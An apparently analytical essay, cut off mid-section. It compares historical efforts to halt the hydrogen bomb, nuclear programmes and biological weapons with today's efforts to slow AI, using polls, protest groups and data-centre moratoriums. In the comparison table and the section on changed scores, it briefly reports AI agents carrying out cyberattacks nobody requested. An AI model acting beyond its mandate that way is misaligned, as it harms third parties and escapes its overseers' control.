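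In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a very different design. Earlier designs had relied on an atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel, but the new one would first use the bomb's X-rays to compress the fuel to a very high density. Most of the technical objections disappeared, and according to Teller, Oppenheimer warmly supported the new approach that June.

Oppenheimer nevertheless joined a last attempt to stop the bomb. In 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that wanted to call off the first full test, hoping that the United States and the Soviet Union could still agree to a ban. The panel found no support in Washington. Truman himself wanted to delay the test by a few days, until after the presidential election, but his officials concluded that even that would be too wasteful. The test went ahead on 1 November and succeeded.

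Oppenheimer made his best-known remark about the bomb in 1954, at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. When you see something "technically sweet", he said, "you go ahead and do it", and you argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. His accusers said he had obstructed the bomb, so he had reason to stress how readily he had come round to it, and the remark may not be a simple confession that scientists can't resist a good design. He also hadn't followed his own rule, since in 1952 he had argued about what to do with the bomb before it had worked.

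### Did the opposition depend on doubts about feasibility?

Oppenheimer says in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) that the committee's objection to the hydrogen bomb was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". But he wondered whether its members would have taken the same view in 1949 if they had known what they learned later, and Bethe thought his own attitude might have been different.

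If doubts about feasibility had been the main reason for opposition, scientists should have objected most when the bomb looked least likely to work. The history that Galison and Bernstein reconstruct is messier:

| Period | How feasible the bomb looked | What leading scientists did |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 to mid-1945 | Probably feasible | Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended pursuing it |
| Autumn 1945 | Probably feasible | Oppenheimer, Fermi and two colleagues advised against it |
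| October 1949 | Better than even chance within five years | Oppenheimer, Fermi and six others opposed a crash programme |
| Late 1950 | Doubtful | Fermi and Bethe worked on it |
| From spring 1951 | Very likely | Many former opponents helped, and open opposition faded |

Hiroshima, the Soviet atomic test and the Korean War seem to have influenced these scientists at least as much as any calculation. Still, the new design mattered to people whose opposition was conditional. Bethe had always said he might work on the bomb if the Soviet Union seemed likely to get it. While the bomb looked unworkable, he could hope that nobody would ever have one. Once he knew it could work, he had to assume that Soviet physicists could build it too, and he wanted the United States to build it first.

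Doubts about feasibility can unite people who would disagree about what to do if the technology worked. Some would still refuse to build it, while others would join the race. A single good idea about how to make it work can therefore split the coalition, and opponents can't control when somebody will have that idea.

Whether the opposition delayed the bomb also depends on how inevitable that idea was. Bethe called it a matter of inspiration and thought more money and staff would not have produced it sooner. Teller thought it grew naturally out of earlier work. He told the hearing that the United States could have had the bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given the project moral support in 1945. Both men had a stake in the question, since Bethe was defending colleagues accused of causing delay and Teller was complaining about it. Wellerstein reports that Soviet scientists had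 worked out the essentials by the spring of 1954, though historians aren't sure they did so entirely on their own. If they did, the idea probably depended less on Teller's genius than Bethe believed.

American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet Union. According to a note accompanying Bethe's history of the bomb, the Soviet programme had begun by 1949 at the latest, before Truman made his decision. By 1954, Oppenheimer had concluded that America probably could not have prevented a Soviet bomb.

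It might have been safe to wait, however. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York judges that the advisers Truman overruled were basically correct. York had been the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller campaigned for, so he was not a natural opponent of the bomb. The Soviet Union didn't test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, 20 months after the United States had tested one that an aircraft could carry. The United States also had a partial substitute, a purely atomic bomb forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It exploded this bomb two weeks after the 1952 test, but that did nothing to reduce enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. The 20-month gap suggests that the United States could have safely delayed, but it doesn't show that either country would have given up the weapon for good.

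### Why most nuclear weapons programmes ended

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Maas, in his essay for Verfassungsblog, says that governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. People who cite nuclear weapons as proof that governments can't control technology usually have the first builders in mind rather than this later history.

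That count includes programmes that governments only considered, some of which may never have got far. Maas also describes dozens of programmes as "voluntarily cancelled", which seems to overstate how many were voluntary. Iraq lost its programme through war and inspections, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their efforts under heavy pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection.

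Sweden is a better test of opposition because it was a rich democracy that nobody attacked or occupied. In the 1950s its defence researchers concluded that they could make a bomb if they had the plutonium, and they envisaged an arsenal of 100 tactical weapons. Wennstrom writes in the Spectator that Sweden's Lansen aircraft could in theory have carried such weapons to Soviet-controlled Baltic ports. By 1968 the country could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010).

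On 19 August 1968, Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and publicly agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. It later became one of the most recognised advocates of disarmament, as Physics Today's *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* describes. Sweden had nearly acquired the technical ability to produce nuclear weapons when it lost the political will to do so, a distinction Cole draws in *Atomic Bombast*.

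Public opposition was one reason Sweden did not build a bomb. In 1956 the women's federation of the governing Social Democrats came out against a Swedish bomb, and Wennstrom says the issue could have split the party. The risk of a split gave objectors much more influence than the American physicists had. Truman could overrule a committee of advisers with little political risk, but a Swedish prime minister who overruled half his party might have lost office.

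The opponents also had help from Sweden's armed forces, who didn't share their moral objections but worried about the cost. Jonter adds that the weapons plans conflicted with the country's goals for civilian nuclear power, that the United States discouraged the Swedes from building a bomb, and that international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons were getting stronger. Wennstrom also mentions an American promise of nuclear protection. Sweden was officially neutral, so it couldn't openly rely on such a promise, but its leaders may have thought the United States would defend them anyway. That would have given them less reason to build their own bomb.

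It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. The government postponed a final decision for years to keep its options open, and in that time the costs became clearer and the treaty took shape. Opposition probably mattered most because it made an early decision to build too risky for the party, which left time for the other reasons to accumulate.

### Weapons that armies could do without

Military planners lost little when they gave up radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material to poison people or land. Maas lists the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union among the countries that abandoned them. Moral objections from the hydrogen bomb's opponents can't explain why these countries did so, because the 1949 report that condemned the hydrogen bomb also supported preparations for radiological warfare.

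Low military value better explains why armies didn't adopt radiological weapons. Radioactive material is dangerous to handle, loses strength in storage and may take days or weeks to disable a soldier. A country with reactors could make atomic bombs instead. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979, but negotiators never completed it. Armies still didn't adopt the weapons, so neither a ban nor verification was needed.

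Teller's proposed ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was also never built. One reason may be that, by DuBridge's arithmetic, it would release as much energy as a thousand ten-megaton bombs but destroy only about a tenth as much area.

Public objections probably mattered more in the case of weather weapons. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to prolong the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The flights stopped in July 1972, after journalists had exposed the operation and senators had begun asking about it. Maas credits treaties with ending Vietnam-era weather control programmes, but the treaty banning hostile changes to the environment opened for signature only in 1977, so publicity is a likelier cause. The military also had a weak case for continuing, because it was never clear how much extra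 rain the flights had produced.

Sometimes one country gives up a weapon and another later develops it. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, when ballistic missiles could already do the job. In October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. This was Joy's best example of relinquishment. It is a stronger example than radiological weapons because biological weapons might well have worked. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas.

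Americans had become more hostile to chemical and biological warfare by then. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew protests at home and abroad. But Nixon also had military reasons to give up biological weapons. They were slow and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

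Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made a similar case to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. He argued that biological weapons added little to American power but could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people, so the United States would be safer if nobody developed them. An official with no moral qualms could accept this argument. The hydrogen bomb had thus become a substitute for biological weapons, which made them easier to give up.

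The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

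Oppenheimer and his colleagues had hoped in 1949 that American restraint would set an example. When the United States gave up biological weapons twenty years later, the Soviet Union did not follow. Some people who worked in the Soviet programme later said that their superiors had assumed the Americans were lying. Without inspections, neither side could easily have proved its honesty, because a laboratory that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge would have been much easier to check, since a hydrogen bomb test is hard to hide.

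The convention still had some value. Nearly every country has now joined it, and none openly keeps biological weapons, although the American government accuses Russia and North Korea of having secret programmes. A government that cheats has to hide the work from its public and most of its army, which makes the weapons harder to use as a threat.

### Stopping the first builder and limiting the followers

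Opponents in these cases never stopped a great power from becoming the first to build a weapon that its leaders considered both decisive and achievable. They had their best chance with the hydrogen bomb. The government's own chief scientific advisers objected before anyone had a working design, and other countries could probably have detected a violation of a ban. But Truman and Acheson didn't trust the Soviet Union to hold back, and the opponents had no way to make them wait.

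Opponents have had more success in limiting how many countries follow the first builder. A country that wants its first nuclear weapon often depends on foreign suppliers for reactors or fuel, and on an ally that can threaten to withdraw its protection. Countries that already have the bomb have selfish reasons to keep others from getting it. The first country to build a weapon has no protector that already has it, and no existing owners trying to stop it.

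Whether later countries hold back from building a weapon also depends partly on whether another country has already built it. Sweden could more easily do without a bomb if it expected American bombs to deter a Soviet attack. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reflects the same inequality, since it let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, while every other country that joined promised not to acquire any.

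Getting a country to give up weapons it has already built is even harder. South Africa is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It had six and gave them up when it had much less to fear from its enemies. The Cold War was ending, and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them.

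## How far the historical cases apply to AI

People who argue about whether anyone can stop AI often list past technologies that were built despite objections, or ones that were abandoned. Neither kind of list can show how often restraint works, because the people who compiled it chose the cases already knowing how they ended.

### Why counting cases misleads

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that we undercount restraint because new weapons and broken treaties are memorable, while proposals that nobody built tend to get only a brief mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Suppose that people built 80 out of 100 dangerous technologies and held back from the other 20. If historians know about all 80 but only five of the 20, restraint will seem to have happened in about 6 per cent of cases instead of 20 per cent.

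Maas has been collecting overlooked cases of restraint and at one point had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more analysis. But looking for restraint creates the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds possible cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then investigates a promising one. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often it happens because nobody is recording the cases in which people gave in to temptation.

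Lists like these also include projects that ended for ordinary reasons. One of Maas's examples is Project West Ford, an American scheme to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The needles reached orbit in 1963 and worked, but communications satellites soon did the job better. AI Impacts lists airships, which had to compete with much faster aeroplanes, as a plausible case it has not investigated.

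Maas says that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and lost it because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. One reader, Gietelink Oldenziel, thought this effect was far too weak to explain the decline and suspected batteries instead, which improved about fivefold in energy density between 1990 and 2020. Another replied that culture and engineering are hard to separate, since people who cared more about exhaust fumes would have invested more in batteries. That may be true, but poor batteries were reason enough for many buyers to choose petrol. Electric cars declined because buyers chose petrol cars, not because of a political fight, so we can learn little from the case about opposition.

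A few genuine cases of people giving up a tempting technology are enough to refute the claim that nobody ever does. Asking what the successful cases had in common is more useful for predicting what will happen with AI.

### What seems to decide the outcome

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz answers that the differences can be informative too, because they can show where a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

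How much the builder stands to gain seems to matter most. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) studies attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onwards and concludes that a weapon's military value most influences whether states want to restrict it. It builds on the work of Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both found that effective weapons are the hardest to regulate. Crootof thought public opinion could influence a ban but was "far from decisive".

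A builder gains less if a substitute exists, if other people get most of the benefits, or if the benefits take a long time to arrive. It also matters whether the work covers its costs before it is finished. Truman could have cancelled the hydrogen bomb in 1950 without taking anything away from anyone, because nobody had one yet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds no perfect precedent for halting AI, partly because earlier technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful well before it becomes dangerous enough to stop.

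Opponents can stop a technology more easily when they can see the work and only a few builders can do it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that governments control physical things much more easily than knowledge or software. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, but officials trying to control encryption had no similar material to look for.

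A simple rule also helps. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of "no gas", which leaves little room for argument. AI is harder to define. A half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

Accidents can also change what governments will consider. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, though it is hard to tell how much such events create opposition and how much they just give existing opponents an example. Deliberate use of a technology can have a similar effect. After the atomic bombings of Japan, governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, which would normally have sounded naive. According to research that Hatz reviews, governments were no longer open to such ideas by about 1951. The Soviet Union had rejected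 the American proposal, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead.

The last feature is how much failure opponents can tolerate. AI Impacts argues that stopping half of all nuclear plants removes about half of the harm, but stopping half of all AI projects might achieve almost nothing if a single system could endanger the whole world. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast between AI and coal.

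In the table, "helps" means that a feature favours people who want to hold the technology back, and "hinders" means that it favours the builders. The scores are rough judgements.

| Feature | Nuclear power | Solar geoengineering | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Biological weapons, from 1969 | AI | Reason for AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Helps | Hinders | Simpler tools can do some of the work of advanced AI, but nothing else could do nearly all of it. |
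| Who keeps the benefits | Mixed | Helps | Hinders | Hinders | Hinders | Companies can charge for their models, and armies can keep theirs secret. |
| Profits along the way | Mixed | Helps | Helps | Helps | Hinders | Developers sell each model while they work on the next. |
| Speed of advantage | Helps | Mixed | Hinders | Helps | Hinders | A developer can run a finished model in existing data centres almost at once. |
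| Visibility of the work | Helps | Helps | Helps | Hinders | Mixed | Large data centres are conspicuous, but outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. |
| Number of able builders | Hinders | Mixed | Helps | Hinders | Mixed | Few companies can train the best models, but many more people could run a copy. |
| Dramatic accident | Helps | Hinders | Hinders | Mixed | Mixed | AI agents have carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, but nothing on the scale of Chernobyl has happened. |
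| Effect of one failure of control | Helps | Hinders | Mixed | Mixed | Hinders | One superintelligence that nobody could control might endanger everyone. |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake because the features aren't equally important. In 1950 only two countries were likely to build a hydrogen bomb soon, and each could probably have detected the other's tests, yet both went ahead. Biological weapons were easier to hide and within reach of many more countries, but most governments gave them up. These weapons were slow and unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons instead. In these two cases, what the builder expected to gain mattered more than how easily others could control the work.

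That is a bad sign for people who hope to stop AI, because AI scores worst on the features that determine how much the builder gains. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and it is easy to call a feature decisive when you already know the outcome.

### Could ordinary regulation be enough?

Maas was cautious about AI for similar reasons. He thought countries had found it easier to give up a technology on their own when development was long and uncertain with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022 he judged that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. He added that AI lacked many features that had made joint bans on weapons possible. His survey made him less pessimistic about restraint in general, but he didn't think restraint would be easy for AI.

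Heninger is more confident that ordinary institutions could hold AI back. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, October 2023), he asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear power stations until 2023. The listener might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger says that regulators instead tightened the rules until new plants were no longer worth building, while other industries kept growing. He thinks the same could happen to AI.

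Heninger admits that his dates are a little unfair. They run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and the reactor completed in 2023 had been under construction since 2013. Regulation was also only one reason American reactors became so expensive. Still, a large industry stalled for decades without a dictatorship.

Heninger argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. A common objection is that researchers would move to a country with looser rules. He replies that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Other countries find it much easier, he says, to copy a technology that already exists.

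The history of weapons suggests the reverse. Opponents failed to stop the first hydrogen bomb, but governments have had considerable success limiting how many countries get nuclear weapons. The difference is probably that Heninger is thinking mainly of companies, which need their government's permission, whereas governments themselves built the first nuclear weapons. His argument applies to AI as long as governments treat it as an industry to regulate. If they come to see it as a weapon they must have, the hydrogen bomb is a better guide. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that commercial and military AI are very hard to separate, because commercial advances also have military uses.

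Heninger's point about clusters also applies better to an industry with only one leading country. China could catch up in AI even if developers stayed in California, because Chinese companies are only months behind.

Heninger recognises that AI is easier to transmit than most technologies and that researchers can work on it remotely. But he notes that several stages of the chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies, and he expects AI methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause because money and talent would go elsewhere. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, however, expected AI chips to be cheap and power-efficient within 10 to 20 years.

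Most of Heninger's precedents lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a permanent ban. He cites Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2023 that increasingly strict regulation might hold back AI research for 50 years, although Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, and in 2025 he and his co-authors claimed in their essay that the future of AI is already written. The two positions are compatible if 50 years counts as only a delay, but a delay that long would matter to most people alive today.

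### Scores that have changed

AI has become much more obviously valuable since Maas and Heninger wrote. Heninger argued that policymakers couldn't distinguish AI companies' promises from the hype around other technologies. That was reasonable in 2023, but is much harder to defend now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In April 2023, AI Impacts cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that companies expected to profit from AI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent almost that much on computing in three months of 2026.

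Two other changes favour opponents. Maas wrote before AI agents had carried out large unrequested cyberattacks, so accidents would then have scored "hinders". His judgement that public aversion was weak also looks out of date, since polls now show widespread worry. But that worry hasn't made AI research shameful. Dasdan still rates the reputational damage from developing AI as low, because leading the field brings prestige.

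Peter Barnett reports that the vast majority of AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find. But it is becoming harder to find as the number of AI chips in smaller countries grows rapidly, partly through smuggling, and leading companies continue to publish research on training models across scattered sites.

### Scores that people dispute

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions of his own and finds AI less favourable for coordination on most of them. These are also one person's ratings, so they only weakly support the scores in the table.

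He thinks AI has no close substitute. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize agree, but Drago proposes specialised systems and tools that assist workers.

People also disagree about how many actors can build advanced AI because they count different things. Dasdan includes universities, open-source communities and companies that use AI, and so finds a large and growing number. Peter Barnett treats the United States and China as the main developers, a count that is more relevant to a ban on training the most capable models. If somebody released a dangerous model, however, governments would have to control everyone able to run it, and Dasdan's count would be a better estimate of that number.

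The most important disagreement is over whether one failure would be enough for disaster. Scher and colleagues say that superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, would threaten everyone. AI Impacts says only that a single powerful system may pose a global risk. If the harm instead grew gradually with the number of systems, as it does with power stations, a ban that some developers evaded would still do some good, and Heninger's comparison with nuclear power would be much stronger.

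Some of these scores may worsen permanently. Peter Barnett thinks governments could reverse their refusal to accept inspections, or reduce the influence of AI companies. But he considers it almost impossible to undo progress in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model. He also warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

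## What public opposition to AI has achieved

People who object to AI have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres in the United States. There is no clear case of them stopping a company from training a more capable model. Most people who disapprove of AI take no action against it, and many of those who do act are trying to keep their electricity bills down or protect their water supply.

### What the polls measure

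The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Most Democrats (76 per cent) and most Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too quickly.

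The question was only about speed, so the 64 per cent who answered "too quickly" is not an estimate of support for prevention. Someone who wants companies to spend six more months on safety tests would have given the same answer as someone who wants AI banned for ever. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, so at least three in ten must have wanted both.

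Wording also changes the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle option. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the difference depends on the question.

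Far fewer Americans accept the most extreme warning about AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 22 per cent agreed with Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 50 per cent disagreed. Yudkowsky's hope that governments would stop out of self-preservation depends on leaders believing something like this.

Attitudes to AI vary a lot between countries. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI on average, and people in Europe and North America are more nervous. Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in poorer countries tend to be more urban and educated than the population, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, a worldwide ban would need support from governments whose citizens mostly expect to benefit from AI.

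More than a billion people already use AI, including many who worry about it. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew poll from June in which Americans took a negative view of AI despite using it more than ever. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

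A person can use a product and wish society had less of it without being a hypocrite. A programmer who gives up AI will probably fall behind her colleagues without slowing AI down. But her subscription helps pay for the next model, even if she opposes AI. So far, wide use of AI has not reconciled Americans to it, whereas IVF became more popular as more people benefited from it.

### Why disapproval may not become prevention

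Americans who want slower AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, but this helps his opponents little if voters expect no better from them.

AI also competes with other issues at elections. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections, although candidates in both parties increasingly campaign on it. An issue that doesn't decide an election can still change policy if both candidates adopt the popular position. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) examined the races for governor in ten states with large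 data-centre plans. All 20 major-party nominees wanted either to pause construction (nine) or to impose conditions on it (11).

But pausing construction and preventing advanced AI are very different aims, and opponents of AI have many others. A truck driver may want to keep his job, an illustrator may want payment for her work, and a parent may want chatbots kept away from children. A government could satisfy all three without limiting how capable AI becomes. Partisan differences make it even harder for opponents to agree on a joint programme. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats consider the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about protecting workers but disagreed more about the environment and competing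 with other countries.

Regulation has the broadest support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* finds that 65 per cent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But people who want more regulation could have in mind anything from labels on AI-generated pictures to Yudkowsky's treaty.

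The industry can also spend heavily to keep regulation mild. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI companies. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards. That group doesn't want to ban advanced AI either, so supporters of a ban have no donor of comparable size.

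### The superintelligence statement and the protest groups

The best-known public demand for prevention is a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

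The statement's second condition would give the public a veto, but it doesn't explain how anyone would measure public buy-in. The result of a poll would depend on whether the pollster offered a middle option. It is also unclear whether Americans could consent on behalf of everyone else. The statement is short enough to avoid these arguments, which is probably one reason such different people could sign it.

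The institute, a campaign group, also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, which found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent favoured the existing pattern of fast, lightly regulated development. The 64 per cent included both people who would never accept superhuman AI and people who would accept it once it was safe. OpenAI's leaders also say they want safety first, but they still intend to build smarter AI.

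Several smaller groups have tried to campaign on this concern. The Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 to seek an international halt to training the most powerful models. It holds legal demonstrations and encourages supporters to write to politicians. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, also uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 one of its organisers, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office for about a month. Two other men fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, but neither company stopped developing AI.

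ControlAI, a British group, concentrates on briefing politicians. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is some evidence that politicians are worried but reluctant to speak first. Still, a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting against an industry that the government wants to attract.

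Protests against AI itself have also struggled to draw crowds. About sixty people took part in a PauseAI demonstration outside Google DeepMind in June 2025. A year later, Seattle's city council received more than 98,000 emails before voting unanimously to freeze new large data centres, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. The numbers aren't directly comparable because sending an email takes much less effort than attending a demonstration, but Seattle's residents were asking for something their council had the power to do.

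### Why people fight data centres

Residents near a proposed data centre have most of the advantages that Olson and Mokyr described. They are few enough to organise, they live close together, and each has a lot to lose. They also have access to a veto point, the county board, which can often refuse permission. Aton (2026) notes in *Coming to a county near you* that the largest technology companies find local politics hard to navigate because they would have to lobby hundreds of separate governments.

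The most common complaint is the cost of electricity. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) cites university researchers who expect data centres to raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by 2030. Residents also object to noise, water use and secret negotiations between developers and local officials. Korolov also cites an Embold Research survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, up from 42 per cent a year earlier.

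Data Center Watch has identified 843 groups opposing data centers, in every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Many local governments have responded with moratoriums, or temporary halts. Interconnected, an investor's newsletter, counted 55 active moratoriums in April 2026 and 183 by August. By October there were more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

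### Two counts that seem to conflict

Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 American data center projects, worth $130 billion in total, in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). In the second quarter, the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, reviewed each project in areas with moratoriums. In October it concluded that the moratoriums would probably delay only three, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts out of 21. (A gigawatt is roughly what 700,000 American homes use.) It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

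| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | Capacity that moratoriums are likely to delay |
| Period | First and second quarters of 2026 | Moratoriums as of October 2026 |
| Result | 75 projects worth $130 billion, then 45 worth $68 billion | Three projects, or 2.3 of 21 gigawatts |
| What the count leaves out | Whether a developer builds the same capacity elsewhere | The Texas pause, and projects that opponents stopped without a moratorium |
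| Who runs it | 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company that sells the full report | A firm that sells data and forecasts about data-centre construction |

Both counts could be accurate. Suppose a county refuses to permit a one-gigawatt campus after months of protest, and the developer buys land two counties away and opens there in 2028. Data Center Watch would record a blocked project worth billions of dollars. SemiAnalysis would not add the refusal to its count of moratoriums, because the county only rejected one project. The country would still get the same computing capacity, perhaps a little later.

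"Blocked or delayed" also combines very different outcomes. Of the $64 billion of projects in Data Center Watch's first report, in 2025, $18 billion were blocked and $46 billion were delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline had recorded only nine cancelled projects by February 2026 and found that most of the others were only delayed. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late, and even a project that faces local opposition may be late for another reason, such as waiting for an electrical transformer.

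Dollars are also hard to convert into gigawatts. An AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt with its chips and perhaps $12 billion without them, so the $130 billion could represent anything from less than three gigawatts to nearly eleven, depending on what each developer included in its announcement.

The two firms also look at projects at different stages. The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Many of these were new proposals, which are the easiest to stop. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, so opposition in 2026 would mainly affect the figures for 2028 and later.

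Each firm has a commercial reason to prefer its own conclusion. Data Center Watch sells information about political risk, which is more valuable when the risk looks high. SemiAnalysis has staked its reputation on forecasts of very fast construction. Its *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) predicts more than 50 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2027, whereas the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25. SemiAnalysis has the better evidence. It identified 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction that should add more than 24 gigawatts in 2027, so Gerstner's guess allows for almost no new capacity from other sites. But Gerstner could be closer if many of those campuses are late.

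The fall from 75 projects to 45 is also ambiguous. Opposition may have peaked, or developers may have stopped proposing sites where they expected opposition, and nobody can count projects that were never proposed.

### Why most moratoriums miss

According to Tom's Hardware, most local moratoriums miss the site, the permit or the timeline.

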